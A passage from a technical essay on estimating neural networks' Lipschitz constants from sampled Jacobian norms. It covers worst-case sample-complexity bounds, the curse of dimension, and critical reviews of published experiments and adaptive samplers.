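Choosing inputs more cleverly doesn't remove the problem either. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, study algorithms that search for an unknown function's maximum by evaluating it one point at a time, and may use earlier values to choose the next point. They prove that for any such algorithm, any number of evaluations n and any error C, there is a Lipschitz function on which the algorithm falls short of the maximum by at least C, with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

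Suppose we divide the domain into K small cells and run the algorithm on a constant function. It visits at most n cells, so at least one cell has a probability of n/K or less of being visited. If we add a tall spike in that cell, the algorithm obtains the same values as on the constant function unless it visits the cell. The same argument applies to Lipschitz estimation, with the Jacobian norm as the unknown function. With one input, any non-negative continuous function can be a Jacobian norm, because it is the slope of its own integral.

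This is consistent with the convergence result because the spike depends on the algorithm and on n. Enough samples will find the steepest region of any fixed network, but for any fixed number of samples, some network has a spike that they all miss. The argument also assumes that the algorithm only evaluates the function. An algorithm that reads the network's weights can rule out some hidden spikes, though computing L exactly from the weights is NP-hard.

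### What N random samples do establish

Random samples do limit how common larger Jacobian norms can be. Rank all inputs by their Jacobian norm and consider the top share ε of the sampling distribution, say the steepest 1%. If at least one sample lands in this top share, the sampled maximum is at least as large as the smallest norm there, so at most a share ε of inputs can have a norm above the sampled maximum. The statement can fail only if all N samples miss the top share, which has probability

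(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/N. So with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/N of the sampling distribution has a Jacobian norm above the sampled maximum. For 95% confidence, this bound is about 3/N.

| Samples N | Largest share that can lie above the sampled maximum, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,048 | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
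| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The bound holds for any network and any number of inputs, with no assumption about smoothness. It is a simple case of the scenario approach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes this approach as replacing an infinite family of constraints with a finite random sample of them, which gives a high-confidence bound on the probability of violating a constraint. Here the constraint at each input is that the Jacobian norm does not exceed the sampled maximum.

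The bound limits how common larger norms are, but not how large they are. If 1,000 samples from the three-unit network give a maximum of 1, we can say with 95% confidence that the network is steeper than that on at most 0.30% of inputs. This is true, since the actual share is 0.1%, but it would still be true if the slope on that 0.1% were 50,000. Ruling out a steep share of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples.

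Whether the share matters depends on the use. The bound directly describes how sensitive the network is at a typical input, provided future inputs come from the same distribution. But a robustness guarantee has to cover every perturbation within its radius, so a small steep region can invalidate the guarantee for many more inputs than the region contains. With a = 0.4, the steep interval of the three-unit network makes up 0.1% of the domain, but about 20% of inputs lie within 0.1 of it. An attacker can also search for such a region.

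The share applies only to the distribution that the samples came from, so results from uniform noise images don't apply to photographs, or vice versa. The samples must also be independent of the network. Training examples are not, because training adjusts the network to those inputs and may make it flatter or steeper there than at new ones. Held-out data avoid this problem.

### Agreement between random seeds

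Repeating the estimate with K random seeds to check the spread, with N samples per run, amounts to splitting a single run of KN samples into parts. Even if every run gives nearly the same maximum, we can conclude no more about larger values than that single run would support.

When the three-unit network's steep interval has width 10⁻⁶, there is a 99% probability that ten runs with different seeds and 1,000 samples each all give an estimate of 1. The standard deviation across seeds is then zero, even though the estimate is too low by a factor of 50,000. The estimates are identical because each run probably misses the steep interval. The standard deviation measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, so it does not detect an error that all the samples share.

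Disagreement between seeds is more informative. If two seeds return 1 and another returns 50, the sampled maximum has not converged, and L is at least 50. The largest value is better to report than the average because both are lower bounds on L and the largest is closer to it.

A plateau in the sampled maximum as N grows is only weak evidence that the maximum is close to L. Suppose the Jacobian norm has a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. The largest of 2N independent samples is then equally likely to be in the first half or the second, so doubling the sample leaves the maximum unchanged half the time, however large L is. A tenfold increase leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. Plateaus are even more common in ReLU networks, where the norm is constant within each linear region and ties are therefore common.

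### The effect of dimension

The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. If the domain is a ball and the steep region is a ball with a tenth of its radius, the steep region holds 1% of the volume in two dimensions and 10⁻¹⁰ of it in ten. Hitting the steep region at least once with 95% probability takes about 300 uniform samples in two dimensions and 30 billion in ten.

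When the Jacobian norm varies smoothly, a sample can be useful without landing exactly on the steepest point, and the shortfall depends on how close the nearest sample is. Suppose the norm has a single peak of height L at an interior point x*, and that near the peak

‖J(x)‖ ≈ L − c‖x − x*‖²

for some constant c. There is no linear term because the norm is smooth and x* is an interior maximum. Among N uniform samples, about one lands in a ball around x* that holds a share 1/N of the volume. The radius of that ball is proportional to N^(−1/d), so the nearest sample is typically at about that distance, and the shortfall is proportional to its square, N^(−2/d). Malherbe and Vayatis give the general version for random search. If a function falls away from its maximum like the κ-th power of the distance, the error shrinks like N^(−κ/d), and a smooth peak has κ = 2.

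To halve the shortfall, N^(−2/d) has to halve, which takes 2^(d/2) times as many samples.

| Inputs d | Volume share of a ball with a tenth of the radius | Factor on N to halve the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 32 |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁵ |
| 784 | 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ | about 10¹¹⁸ |

With 784 pixels, the formula implies that 1,000 times as many samples would reduce the shortfall by only 1.7%. Even that reduction is hypothetical, because the formula applies once samples land near the peak, and no feasible number of uniform samples would get close enough in 784 dimensions.

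These figures assume that the steep region is small in every direction, but it may not be. If a network applies the three-unit network to the first of 784 pixels and ignores the others, its steep region is a slab that spans the domain in the other 783 directions and holds 0.1% of the volume, just as with one input. The linear regions of a ReLU network have flat sides and may be long and thin, so a large input dimension alone does not show that sampling will fail. But sampling can fail much more badly when the dimension is large, and we can't tell from the sampled norms which case applies.

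Sampling real data instead of uniform noise may also help if the data lie near a surface of much lower dimension and only the network's steepness along that surface matters. But the effective Lipschitz constant also covers the neighbourhood of the data, which has the full dimension.

In high dimension, sampled pairs of inputs give a much looser lower bound than sampled Jacobians. Malherbe and Vayatis show that for any function with Lipschitz constant L on the d-dimensional unit cube, the probability that two random points have a ratio of output difference to input distance above tL is at most 5e^(−cdt²), where c is an absolute constant. For example, if f returns the first of 784 pixels, L = 1 and any single Jacobian gives the exact answer. Two random images, however, differ by about 0.33 in that pixel and are about 11.4 apart, so their ratio is about 0.03. The largest ratio among a million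 random pairs would be about 0.09.

For a twice continuously differentiable function with one output, Chakrabarty and colleagues bound the probability that pairs of samples give a poor estimate of L. With n uniform samples, the probability that no pair's slope comes within an error proportional to δ of L is at most 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where the constant κ depends on d. Halving δ while keeping the same bound takes 2^(2d−1) times as many samples, which is about 520,000 times as many in ten dimensions. The exponent is large because two samples have to fall in narrow cones on opposite sides of the steepest point, so that the line between them runs in nearly the steepest direction. A Jacobian gives the slope in every direction, so one sample near that point is enough.

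### How many evaluations any method needs

The slow rates so far are for random sampling, and a better method might conceivably avoid them. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove that for functions known only through their values, no method can avoid an exponential dependence on dimension. The full theorem is in Huang's doctoral thesis. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, considers functions with one output on a cube of side s whose second partial derivatives exist, are continuous and never exceed K in absolute value. Any method that estimates L to within ε for every such function needs at least

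n ≥ (sK / 20ε)^d

function values, even if they are free of noise and the method chooses each input in the light of earlier values. With s = 1, K = 100 and ε = 1, this is 25 evaluations in two dimensions, about 10 million in ten and about 10⁵⁴⁸ in 784.

The proof uses a bump like the spike above, but gentle enough to respect the limit K. A slightly simplified version compares two functions. The first is zero everywhere, so it has L = 0. The second is zero except for a round bump inside a ball of radius 4ε/K. The bump's steepness grows at rate K from the centre, reaches 2ε at half the radius and falls back to zero at the edge, so this function has L = 2ε. If no evaluation lands in the ball, every evaluation returns zero for both functions, so the method must give them the same estimate. That estimate is wrong by at least ε for one of them.

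Each ball fits in a small cube of side 8ε/K, and the domain holds about (sK/8ε)^d such cubes. A method with fewer evaluations leaves at least one of them empty, and the bump could be there. (Rounding off the bump's sharp changes in curvature makes it smooth enough for the theorem. Huang uses a smoother and wider bump, and the constant in the theorem is 20.)

The theorem is about function values, but the same argument applies to Jacobians. Outside the ball, the functions with and without the bump both have zero value and zero Jacobian. The same lower bound on the number of evaluations therefore applies to the sampled maximum.

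Huang and colleagues also show that the rate is the best possible. Their algorithm divides the domain into small cubes, fits a plane to the function values in each cube by least squares, and reports the slope of the steepest plane. It needs on the order of (sK/ε)^d noise-free values, with a constant that depends on d. Halving the error takes 2^d times as many evaluations in the worst case, compared with 2^(d/2) times as many near a smooth peak. The worst case needs more because functions in Huang's class can have a pointed peak in steepness, where the gradient norm falls at rate K right from the peak. The shortfall at the nearest sample is then proportional to its distance from the peak, rather than to the square of that distance as it is near a smooth peak.

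Noise further increases the number of evaluations needed. If each function value has independent Gaussian noise and the inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the number of evaluations must grow at least as fast as log(1/ε)/ε^(d+4) as ε shrinks. Huang proves this for the closely related task of finding an input where the gradient norm is within ε of L. Halving the error then takes at least 2^(d+4) times as many evaluations, 16 times the factor without noise.

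All these rates depend on the limit K. Huang points out that without one, no finite number of evaluations is guaranteed to be enough. ReLU networks have no such limit because their gradients jump at kinks, so the three-unit network can have an arbitrarily steep slope that sampling misses. The theorem is about the worst function in a large class, so it does not show that a particular trained network contains hidden bumps. It shows only that a method using evaluations alone cannot rule them out with fewer evaluations.

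### Consistency results and their assumptions

An estimator is consistent if it converges in probability to the true value as the sample grows. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that an algorithm for maximising an unknown function is consistent for all Lipschitz functions if and only if its evaluation points eventually cover the domain, meaning that the largest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest evaluation point tends to zero. They assume noise-free values and a convex, closed and bounded domain. A method that stops exploring part of the domain can therefore fail on some Lipschitz function.

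They also prove a result about L itself, for an estimate that takes the largest ratio among pairs of uniform samples and rounds it up to the next value on a fixed list, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Rounding up means that the estimate can be a genuine upper bound. For n samples, it is at least L with probability at least

1 − (1 − Γ)^(n/2),

where n is even and Γ is the probability that a random pair has a ratio above the last value on the list that is smaller than L. In the three-unit network, L = 50 and that value is 32. Only about 2.5 random pairs in a million have a ratio above 32, so the formula gives 95% confidence after about 2.4 million samples. The formula is conservative, because it counts only n/2 separate pairs and the estimator compares all of them. A more serious difficulty is that working out Γ requires knowing L and the function. The theorem guarantees that rounding up works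 eventually, but a user cannot tell whether it has worked yet.

When outputs are noisy, the largest sampled ratio can exceed L, as it can with rounding errors in finite differences, so a different estimate is needed. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, studies random simulations whose average output μ(x) is a Lipschitz function of the input. Keslin's estimate is the smallest λ for which some function with Lipschitz constant at most λ fits the observed averages about as well as noise allows. This estimate is a lower confidence bound, which means it exceeds L with probability at most α, a chosen error probability. Keslin argues that as the number of sampled inputs grows, the method rejects every λ below L with probability tending to 1, so the bound is consistent.

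The assumptions are that the noise is Gaussian with a variance between two positive limits, that the domain is compact, that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the simulation runs more than three times at each input. The number of runs must also vary smoothly from input to input. The input distribution must cover the regions where μ is steep, because a function that differs from μ only where there are no samples fits the data equally well.

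Keslin states that one cannot estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every input, because L is a supremum over all of them. The paper does suggest, however, that a large α makes the estimate more likely to exceed L, so that it can in some sense serve as an upper bound. A large α does this by forcing the fitted function to follow more of the noise. It does not protect against a missed region, since noise at the sampled inputs carries no information about the slope elsewhere.

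### When samples do give an upper bound

Samples give an upper bound on L if the Jacobian cannot change too quickly between them. Suppose the domain is convex and ‖J(x) − J(y)‖ ≤ M‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs, so that M limits the Jacobian's own rate of change. Suppose also that every input in the domain lies within a distance τ of some sample. For any input x, let xᵢ be the nearest sample. Then

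‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖J(xᵢ)‖ + ‖J(x) − J(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ‖J(xᵢ)‖ + Mτ.

Since this is true for every x, L is at most the sampled maximum plus Mτ. Together with the lower bound, it gives a bracket of width Mτ:

sampled maximum ≤ L ≤ sampled maximum + Mτ.

For example, sin(5x) on the interval from 0 to 1 has slope 5 cos(5x), and its second derivative never exceeds 25 in size, so M = 25. A grid of 101 points has spacing 0.01 and τ = 0.005. The largest slope on the grid is 5, at x = 0, and Mτ is 0.125, so L is between 5 and 5.125.

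*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, draws the corresponding distinction for safety conditions on physical systems. A guarantee based only on random samples allows a small share of violations. Knowing a Lipschitz constant rules out violations entirely if balls around the sampled points cover the domain. This result is certain when the points form a grid, but holds only with some confidence when they are random, because random points may leave a gap.

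The number of points needed again grows exponentially with dimension. On a unit cube with g grid points along each axis, the inputs farthest from the grid points are at the cell centers, at distance τ = √d / (2(g − 1)). Keeping Mτ at 0.125 with M = 25 takes 101 points in one dimension, about 20,000 in two and about 10²⁵ in ten. Random sampling has the same problem. A bound from Malherbe and Vayatis shows that, with 95% confidence, a million uniform random points in the two-dimensional unit cube put every input within 0.006 of a sample. In ten dimensions, the same bound gives a distance of 1.15, over a third of the cube's diagonal.

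Choosing points adaptively can reduce the number of evaluations needed. A sample whose norm is far below the maximum rules out values above that maximum over a wide ball, so points can be sparse where the network is flat. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz show that finding the maximum of a function f and certifying it to accuracy ε takes a number of evaluations nearly proportional to the integral of 1/(max f − f(x) + ε)^d over the domain. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, a region where f is 1 below its maximum contributes about 26 billion (11¹⁰) times less per unit of volume than a region at the maximum. But if f is close to its maximum over a substantial part of the domain, the number of evaluations is still on the order of 1/ε^d.

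The argument also requires a proof that M is large enough. Sampling can't provide one, because the largest sampled rate of change is only a lower bound on the true maximum. If every sample in the three-unit network fell outside the steep interval, the estimate would be M = 0, giving an upper bound of L = 1. No finite M exists for this network because its slope jumps at the kinks, and the same is true of ReLU networks generally unless they are linear throughout the domain.

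Smooth activations such as tanh allow a finite M, but it may be very large. If we round off each corner of the three-unit network so that the slope changes from 1 to 50 at a steady rate over a width of 0.0001, M is 490,000. Keeping Mτ below 1 then takes about 245,000 grid points in one input dimension. Proving that M is small would rule out narrow steep regions, because the slope could not rise and fall quickly enough to form one.

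*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) applies a grid argument of this kind in two dimensions. The paper concerns contraction metrics, which are ways of measuring distance under which nearby trajectories of a dynamical system, such as a swinging pendulum, approach each other at a given rate. A metric is valid if a test function is at most zero everywhere in the domain. Preciado computes a certified Lipschitz constant for this function, multiplies it by τ, and accepts the metric only if the function is below zero by at least that margin at every grid point. For polynomial systems, the constant comes from the polynomials' coefficients, and for a small neural network it comes from interval arithmetic, with all rounding in the safe direction.

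The main experiment uses 2,001 points along each axis of a square of side 4, about 4 million in total, and certifies a metric in 19 of 20 training runs. With 121 points along each axis, the margin is so large that only one of 40 runs succeeds. When a network with six tanh units represents the metric, Preciado uses 64 million points and certifies a metric in 13 of 20 runs. Only one of those 13 metrics would also pass on the grid of 4 million points.

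Preciado then estimates the number of points needed in higher dimensions, on the untested assumption that the ratio of the available margin to the Lipschitz constant stays the same. The estimate is 250,000 in two dimensions, 2.4 × 10¹¹ in four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ in six. Preciado also tries adaptive boxes, dividing them further only where the check is inconclusive, but notes that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

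## Experiments that sample more points or search for worse ones

Worst-case theory doesn't establish how much sampling underestimates the Lipschitz constant of the networks people train. Researchers can estimate this by computing the sampled maximum, then measuring how much it rises when they try many more inputs, or harder ones. Khromov and Singh did this for networks ranging from a toy classifier to image models trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They conclude that the sampled maximum over the training set stays close to the effective Lipschitz constant.

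### A toy classifier in two dimensions

The toy classifier sorts points in a square, with coordinates from −5 to 5, into three classes. It has two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, and its training set has 45 points, 15 from each of three overlapping Gaussian distributions. Khromov and Singh trained it until it classified all 45 correctly, then computed three numbers.

| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
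| Sampled maximum over the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Sampled maximum over a million points across the square | 144.2 |
| Weight-product bound | 389.1 |

The million points raise the sampled maximum by only 6%, so the training points had already come close to the new maximum. Khromov and Singh use 144.2 as their estimate of the effective constant, but it is also a sampled maximum and therefore another lower bound on L. The weight-product bound, which multiplies the layers' spectral norms, is a certified upper bound of 389.1. L is therefore known only to be between 144.2 and 389.1.

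In this case 144.2 is probably very close to L, because the test is easier than it looks. The paper describes its fully connected networks as having no bias terms. Multiplying the input of such a ReLU network by a positive number switches no unit on or off, so the Jacobian is the same along each ray from the origin. If the toy classifier also has no bias terms, its Jacobian norm depends only on the angle of the input. A million points cover the angles very densely, and even the 45 training points are only 8° apart on average.

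Khromov and Singh also tried a grid over a larger square, from −10 to 10, and got 144.194 again. Without bias terms, this agreement adds no evidence, because the larger grid covers the same angles. In 40 or 784 dimensions, searching one fewer dimension makes little difference, so success on the toy classifier is a poor guide to larger networks.

### More inputs and harder inputs

Khromov and Singh next tested networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset of 40-number signals in ten classes. They trained the networks on 4,000 examples and then took the maximum over 1,005,000 inputs: the training examples, 1,000 test examples and a million weighted averages λx + (1 − λ)y of two examples, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. This maximum was much closer to the training-set maximum than to the weight-product bound.

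ImageNet takes far more computation. Each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, one column for each colour value of each pixel, and takes up 0.6 GB in single precision. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing the Jacobians for the whole training set would take almost as much computation as training the network. A simple count of passes suggests it would take more. Training for 90 epochs sends each image through the network 90 times, but a full Jacobian takes 1,000 reverse passes per image. Ten rounds of power iteration would take only 21 products per image, but it might underestimate the Jacobian's norm.

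They therefore used samples of the training set for the larger models. For ResNet50, a convolutional network, they used 200,000 random images and repeated the calculation at eleven points in each of three training runs. For a vision transformer, they used 50,000 images and one run. They computed the norm at every training image only for ResNet18, a smaller convolutional network.

For ResNet50, the weight-product bound is already about 10²⁷ before training and ends up about 40 orders of magnitude above the sampled maximum. With a gap this wide, the two bounds barely narrow down the value of L, so Khromov and Singh looked for inputs that might raise the lower bound. They took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms for ResNet18 and averaged every pair, which gives 499,500 different midpoints. (The paper's count of a million is consistent with counting each pair twice.) The norms at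 the midpoints were larger than those across ImageNet, but by less than a factor of two.

That factor describes the shift of the whole distribution of norms, whereas a Lipschitz estimate depends on the extreme right-hand tail. The midpoints also cover very little of the space, because all the midpoints of 1,000 images lie in a flat region of at most 999 dimensions, out of 150,528. They would miss a steep region a short distance from a photograph in any of the other 149,500 or so directions. The MNIST1D test is more thorough in this respect, because averages of 4,000 examples can vary in all 40 dimensions.

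### How much a subset of ImageNet misses

Since the ResNet50 estimate used only part of the training set, Khromov and Singh checked how far a subset's maximum Jacobian norm typically falls below the full set's. They had the norm at every training image for ResNet18, so they drew 1,000 random subsets of each size and averaged their maxima.

| Images in the subset | Average maximum | Standard deviation | Shortfall from the full training set |
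|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 23.7 | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 23.5 | 15.7% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 21.2 | 10.5% |
| 300,000 | 257.0 | 18.9 | 7.8% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 16.9 | 5.9% |

The percentages imply a maximum of about 279 over the full training set. With 200,000 images, the standard deviation is 9% of the estimate and the average shortfall is over 10%, although the paper calls the variance of this procedure minimal. Both figures are small next to 40 orders of magnitude, but they matter when comparing two networks whose estimates differ by 10%.

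The shortfall is relative to the maximum over the full training set, which is itself only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Each doubling of the sample size from 50,000 to 400,000 images adds 13 or 14 to the average maximum, so the estimate is not levelling off. More photographs of the same kind would probably raise it above 279.

### Attacks, noise and pairs of inputs

Khromov and Singh also computed Jacobian norms at adversarial inputs, which are altered to make a network fail. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then altered each image over 1,000 steps to raise its classification loss, keeping it within a distance of 0.5 of the original.

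| Network width | Sampled maximum, original images | Sampled maximum, attacked images | Largest slope from an original to its attacked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 | 118.2 |
| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 | 507.0 |
| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 | 601.2 |
| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 | 140.5 |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 | 102.7 |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 | 86.8 |

The attacked images give a higher maximum for three of the six networks, by at most 4.5%. This is limited evidence because the attack searches for a high loss, not a large Jacobian norm. The average slopes in the last column, measured over distances of up to 0.5, are more informative. They are about 80% of the largest slope at any single image, so these networks are steep over considerable distances and not just in narrow spikes, at least in the directions that attacks take.

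Adding Gaussian noise of various strengths to the MNIST1D examples did not significantly change the sampled maxima either.

For one MNIST1D network they also compared the sampled maximum with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among pairs of training examples. After 3,000 epochs the largest ratio was 4.26 and the sampled maximum was 5.78. After 50,000 epochs they were 8.84 and 19.39, so the largest ratio went from 74% of the sampled maximum to 46%. This is probably because late in training the network steepened mostly over stretches shorter than the distance between examples, and the ratio for a pair averages the change over that whole distance.

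### Are the steepest places near the data?

Khromov and Singh explain these results by arguing that the network's output changes fastest near its decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, and that these boundaries are close to the training data. Adversarial examples support the second point, since a small change to a training image is often enough to cross a boundary. In the toy classifier, a map of the Jacobian norm shows the largest values near the boundaries.

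Their evidence from a larger network is mixed. For a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, misclassified images had large Jacobian norms more often than correctly classified ones, as the explanation predicts. But the correlation between an image's loss and its Jacobian norm was only 0.03. Images near a decision boundary or on the wrong side of it tend to have a high loss, so the correlation should be stronger if the explanation is right. However, a correlation coefficient can miss a nonlinear relation.

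Even if the explanation is correct, a boundary can be near the data without any data point being in the steep region. In the two-class classifier built from the three-unit network with a = 0.4, the decision boundary is at x = 0.4005. Training points at 0.39 and 0.411 are both within 0.011 of the boundary, but the slope at each is 1. Their midpoint is on the boundary, where the slope is 50. Averaging inputs from different classes is therefore a sensible way to look for steep places. A more direct test would repeatedly halve the segment between two differently classified inputs to find where it crosses the boundary, then compute the Jacobian there.

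The harder inputs in these experiments were all made from real data, by averaging examples, attacking them or adding noise. The results therefore concern the effective Lipschitz constant, and make it plausible that the sampled maximum is within a small factor of it for these networks. The global constant could still be far larger, because the experiments tested the image networks only on photographs and inputs derived from them.

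In *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022) tested sampling over the whole input space on networks whose Lipschitz constant is known. They built ReLU networks without bias terms in which the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most. This makes the weight-product bound equal to the Lipschitz constant, which they set to 1 by scaling the weights. The largest ratio of output change to input change found by random search fell further below 1 as the input dimension grew, but network depth made no difference. They point out that these networks are unusually easy for a greedy search, so failing the test is more informative than passing it.

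### Gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm

Instead of drawing more inputs, one can start from an input and change it in whatever direction makes the Jacobian norm grow. For a smooth network, gradient ascent works as follows:

1. At the current input x, find the unit vectors u and v for which uᵀJ(x)v equals the Jacobian norm. Power iteration gives both.
2. Hold u and v fixed and compute the gradient of uᵀJ(x)v with respect to x.
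3. Take a small step along that gradient. If the step leaves the domain, move to the nearest point inside it.
4. Repeat, and report the largest norm found on the way.

Holding u and v fixed gives the right gradient because they maximise uᵀJ(x)v, so small changes in them have no first-order effect. This can fail where two singular values tie for the largest. Every input on the path is in the domain, so the reported norm is a lower bound on L, just like the norm at a random input. It would equal L only if the ascent reached an input where the norm is largest over the domain, and the procedure cannot confirm that it has.

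The function sin(5x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 5 on the interval from 0 to 1, shows how ascent can stop at a local peak. From almost any starting point below 0.942, ascent reaches a slope of size 5, either at x = 0 or near x = 0.628. From a starting point above 0.942, it stops at the edge of the domain, x = 1, where the slope is only 1.42. A search therefore needs many starting points, and in high dimension it may still find only local peaks.

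Luo and colleagues used this kind of search, with the Adam optimiser, to check the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions. Earlier papers had given 1 for both the sigmoid and softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Luo and colleagues prove that the correct values are 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, and their numerical results agree. The search could have missed a larger value, but the proof rules one out.

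Their method requires the network to be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region, so the gradient of its norm is zero there and the ascent does not move. In the three-unit network, an ascent that starts at x = 0.2 stays there, with a slope of 1. Piat and colleagues note the same obstacle for piecewise-linear activations and used ELU when they trained networks to have a chosen Lipschitz constant. ELU's second derivative is nonzero for negative inputs, which gives the ascent a gradient to follow, but it jumps at zero, so ELU is not twice continuously differentiable as they describe it.

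For a ReLU network, one can search for a large Jacobian norm on a smooth approximation, then compute the original network's exact Jacobian norm at the input found. Suppose we replace relu(z) with ln(1 + e^(20z))/20 in the three-unit network with a = 0.4. The smoothed network's slope rises steadily from both ends of the domain to a single peak of about 1.25 at x ≈ 0.4006. That point is inside the steep stretch, so the original network has slope 50 there. An ascent from any starting point would therefore find the exact constant, whereas 1,000 random samples miss it in 37% of runs.

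This search can succeed where sampling fails because the smoothed network depends on all the weights, including those that create the steep stretch. But it isn't guaranteed to find that stretch. If the stretch is only 10⁻⁶ wide, with slope 50,000, the smoothed peak is at about 0.40013, just outside it, and the search returns 1. Replacing 20 with 40 in the formula and continuing the ascent moves the peak inside the stretch. In a network with many units, the smoothing could also blend several steep regions and hide the steepest.

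### Sampling guided by upper confidence bounds

The adaptive sampler that Nazarov and colleagues proposed in September 2025 needs no second derivatives, so it works on ReLU networks. It borrows a rule for bandit problems, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the machines are regions of the domain and the payouts are Jacobian norms. The sampler starts with the whole domain as one region and gives each region the score

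m + c × s × √(ln(t + 1)/k),

where m is the largest norm found in the region, k is the number of samples taken there, s is the variance of their norms, t is the number of samples overall and c is a constant that the user chooses. Each new sample comes from a random point in the region with the highest score. The second term favours regions with few samples or widely varying norms. A region with ten or fewer samples has an infinite score, which ensures that the sampler tries every region at least eleven times. At exponentially spaced intervals, the sampler cuts the region with the highest score in half across its longest side.

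Nazarov and colleagues argue that the estimate converges to L. They also state that the sampler is asymptotically optimal within a class of sampling policies, which follows from earlier work on bandit problems. Neither result bounds the error after a given number of samples.

The convergence argument assumes that the sampler always has some chance of drawing from every part of the domain. This may not hold for a ReLU network, because identical norms are common in such networks. Suppose the first eleven samples in one half of the domain all have slope 1, and the sampler has found a slope of 2 in the other half. The variance in the first half is zero, so its score stays at 1, while the highest score in the other half never falls below 2. The sampler never returns to the first half, even if it contains a stretch with slope 50. Drawing a fixed share of the samples uniformly from the whole domain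 would restore convergence.

In experiments with seven inputs and 60,000 samples, the sampler had smaller errors than uniform sampling. Dividing the domain into equal boxes and sampling each equally did no better than uniform sampling. Another experiment used small networks trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and compared the samplers with LipMIP, which computes the exact constant by integer programming. The table gives the best of five runs. These values are not Euclidean Lipschitz constants, because the baseline algorithm takes the Jacobian's 1-norm, but the relative errors are still informative.

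| Hidden layers | Samples | Exact constant | Uniform sampling | Adaptive sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | 77.09 | 77.08 | 77.08 |
| 8, 8 | 10,000 | 79.25 | 79.02 | 79.02 |
| 20, 20 | 150,000 | 349.67 | 277.22 (−20.7%) | 290.13 (−17.0%) |

Uniform sampling gives very good estimates on the two smallest networks, despite their 784 inputs, probably because these networks have few linear regions and some of the steepest regions are large. On a network with only 40 hidden units, its estimate is 21% below the exact value. The adaptive sampler closes less than a fifth of that gap and takes 45 seconds, compared with 12 for uniform sampling and 6 for computing the exact value.

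The small gain in high dimension is unsurprising. If the sampler cuts a region whenever the number of samples doubles, as in the experiments with seven inputs, 150,000 samples allow only 17 cuts. The sampler can divide the domain along at most 17 of the 784 pixels, and each region still spans the full range of every other pixel.

Sampling can still give an estimate when a network is too deep for the exact method. On a network with five hidden layers of eight units, LipMIP timed out after 300 seconds, while both samplers returned 94.1 in under 25 seconds. LipSDP, which computes a certified upper bound, gave 429.1. Since L is at least 94.1, this bound is at most 356% too high, not at least 356% as Nazarov and colleagues write. Some or all of the gap may come from the samplers underestimating L.

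### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention layers to combine information from different positions in a sequence. These layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so Khromov and Singh give only a sampled estimate for their vision transformer. Researchers can design a transformer to have a finite bound, but the bound may be enormous. The 145-million-parameter model in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reaches 21% accuracy on internet text with a bound below 10, but matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model raises the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

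Sampling can come very close to the exact constant of a single component. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves the constant in its title and then estimates it by perturbing the attention scores of two language models. The largest value on a set of questions about everyday physical tasks was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3. The exact constant is easy to approach because softmax is steepest when two scores are equal and far above the rest, and a model computes many sets of attention scores. The same procedure gave values well below 1/2 on the class scores of the image classifier ResNet50.

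*Chaos in reason* (2026) measures larger parts of a language model, its feed-forward and normalisation blocks. These blocks treat each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, so the Jacobian for one token is small enough to compute exactly. The Jacobian for a whole sequence is too large to store. With 1,000 tokens and 1,000 numbers per token, it would take 4 TB in single precision. Power iteration could still estimate its norm.

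Multiplying the block norms measured at one input does not give an estimate of L for the whole model, because the product is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The product can exceed the norm of the whole Jacobian at that input, since the output direction that one block stretches most may not be the direction that the next block stretches most. Each block may also be steeper at other inputs, so the product can fall below L.

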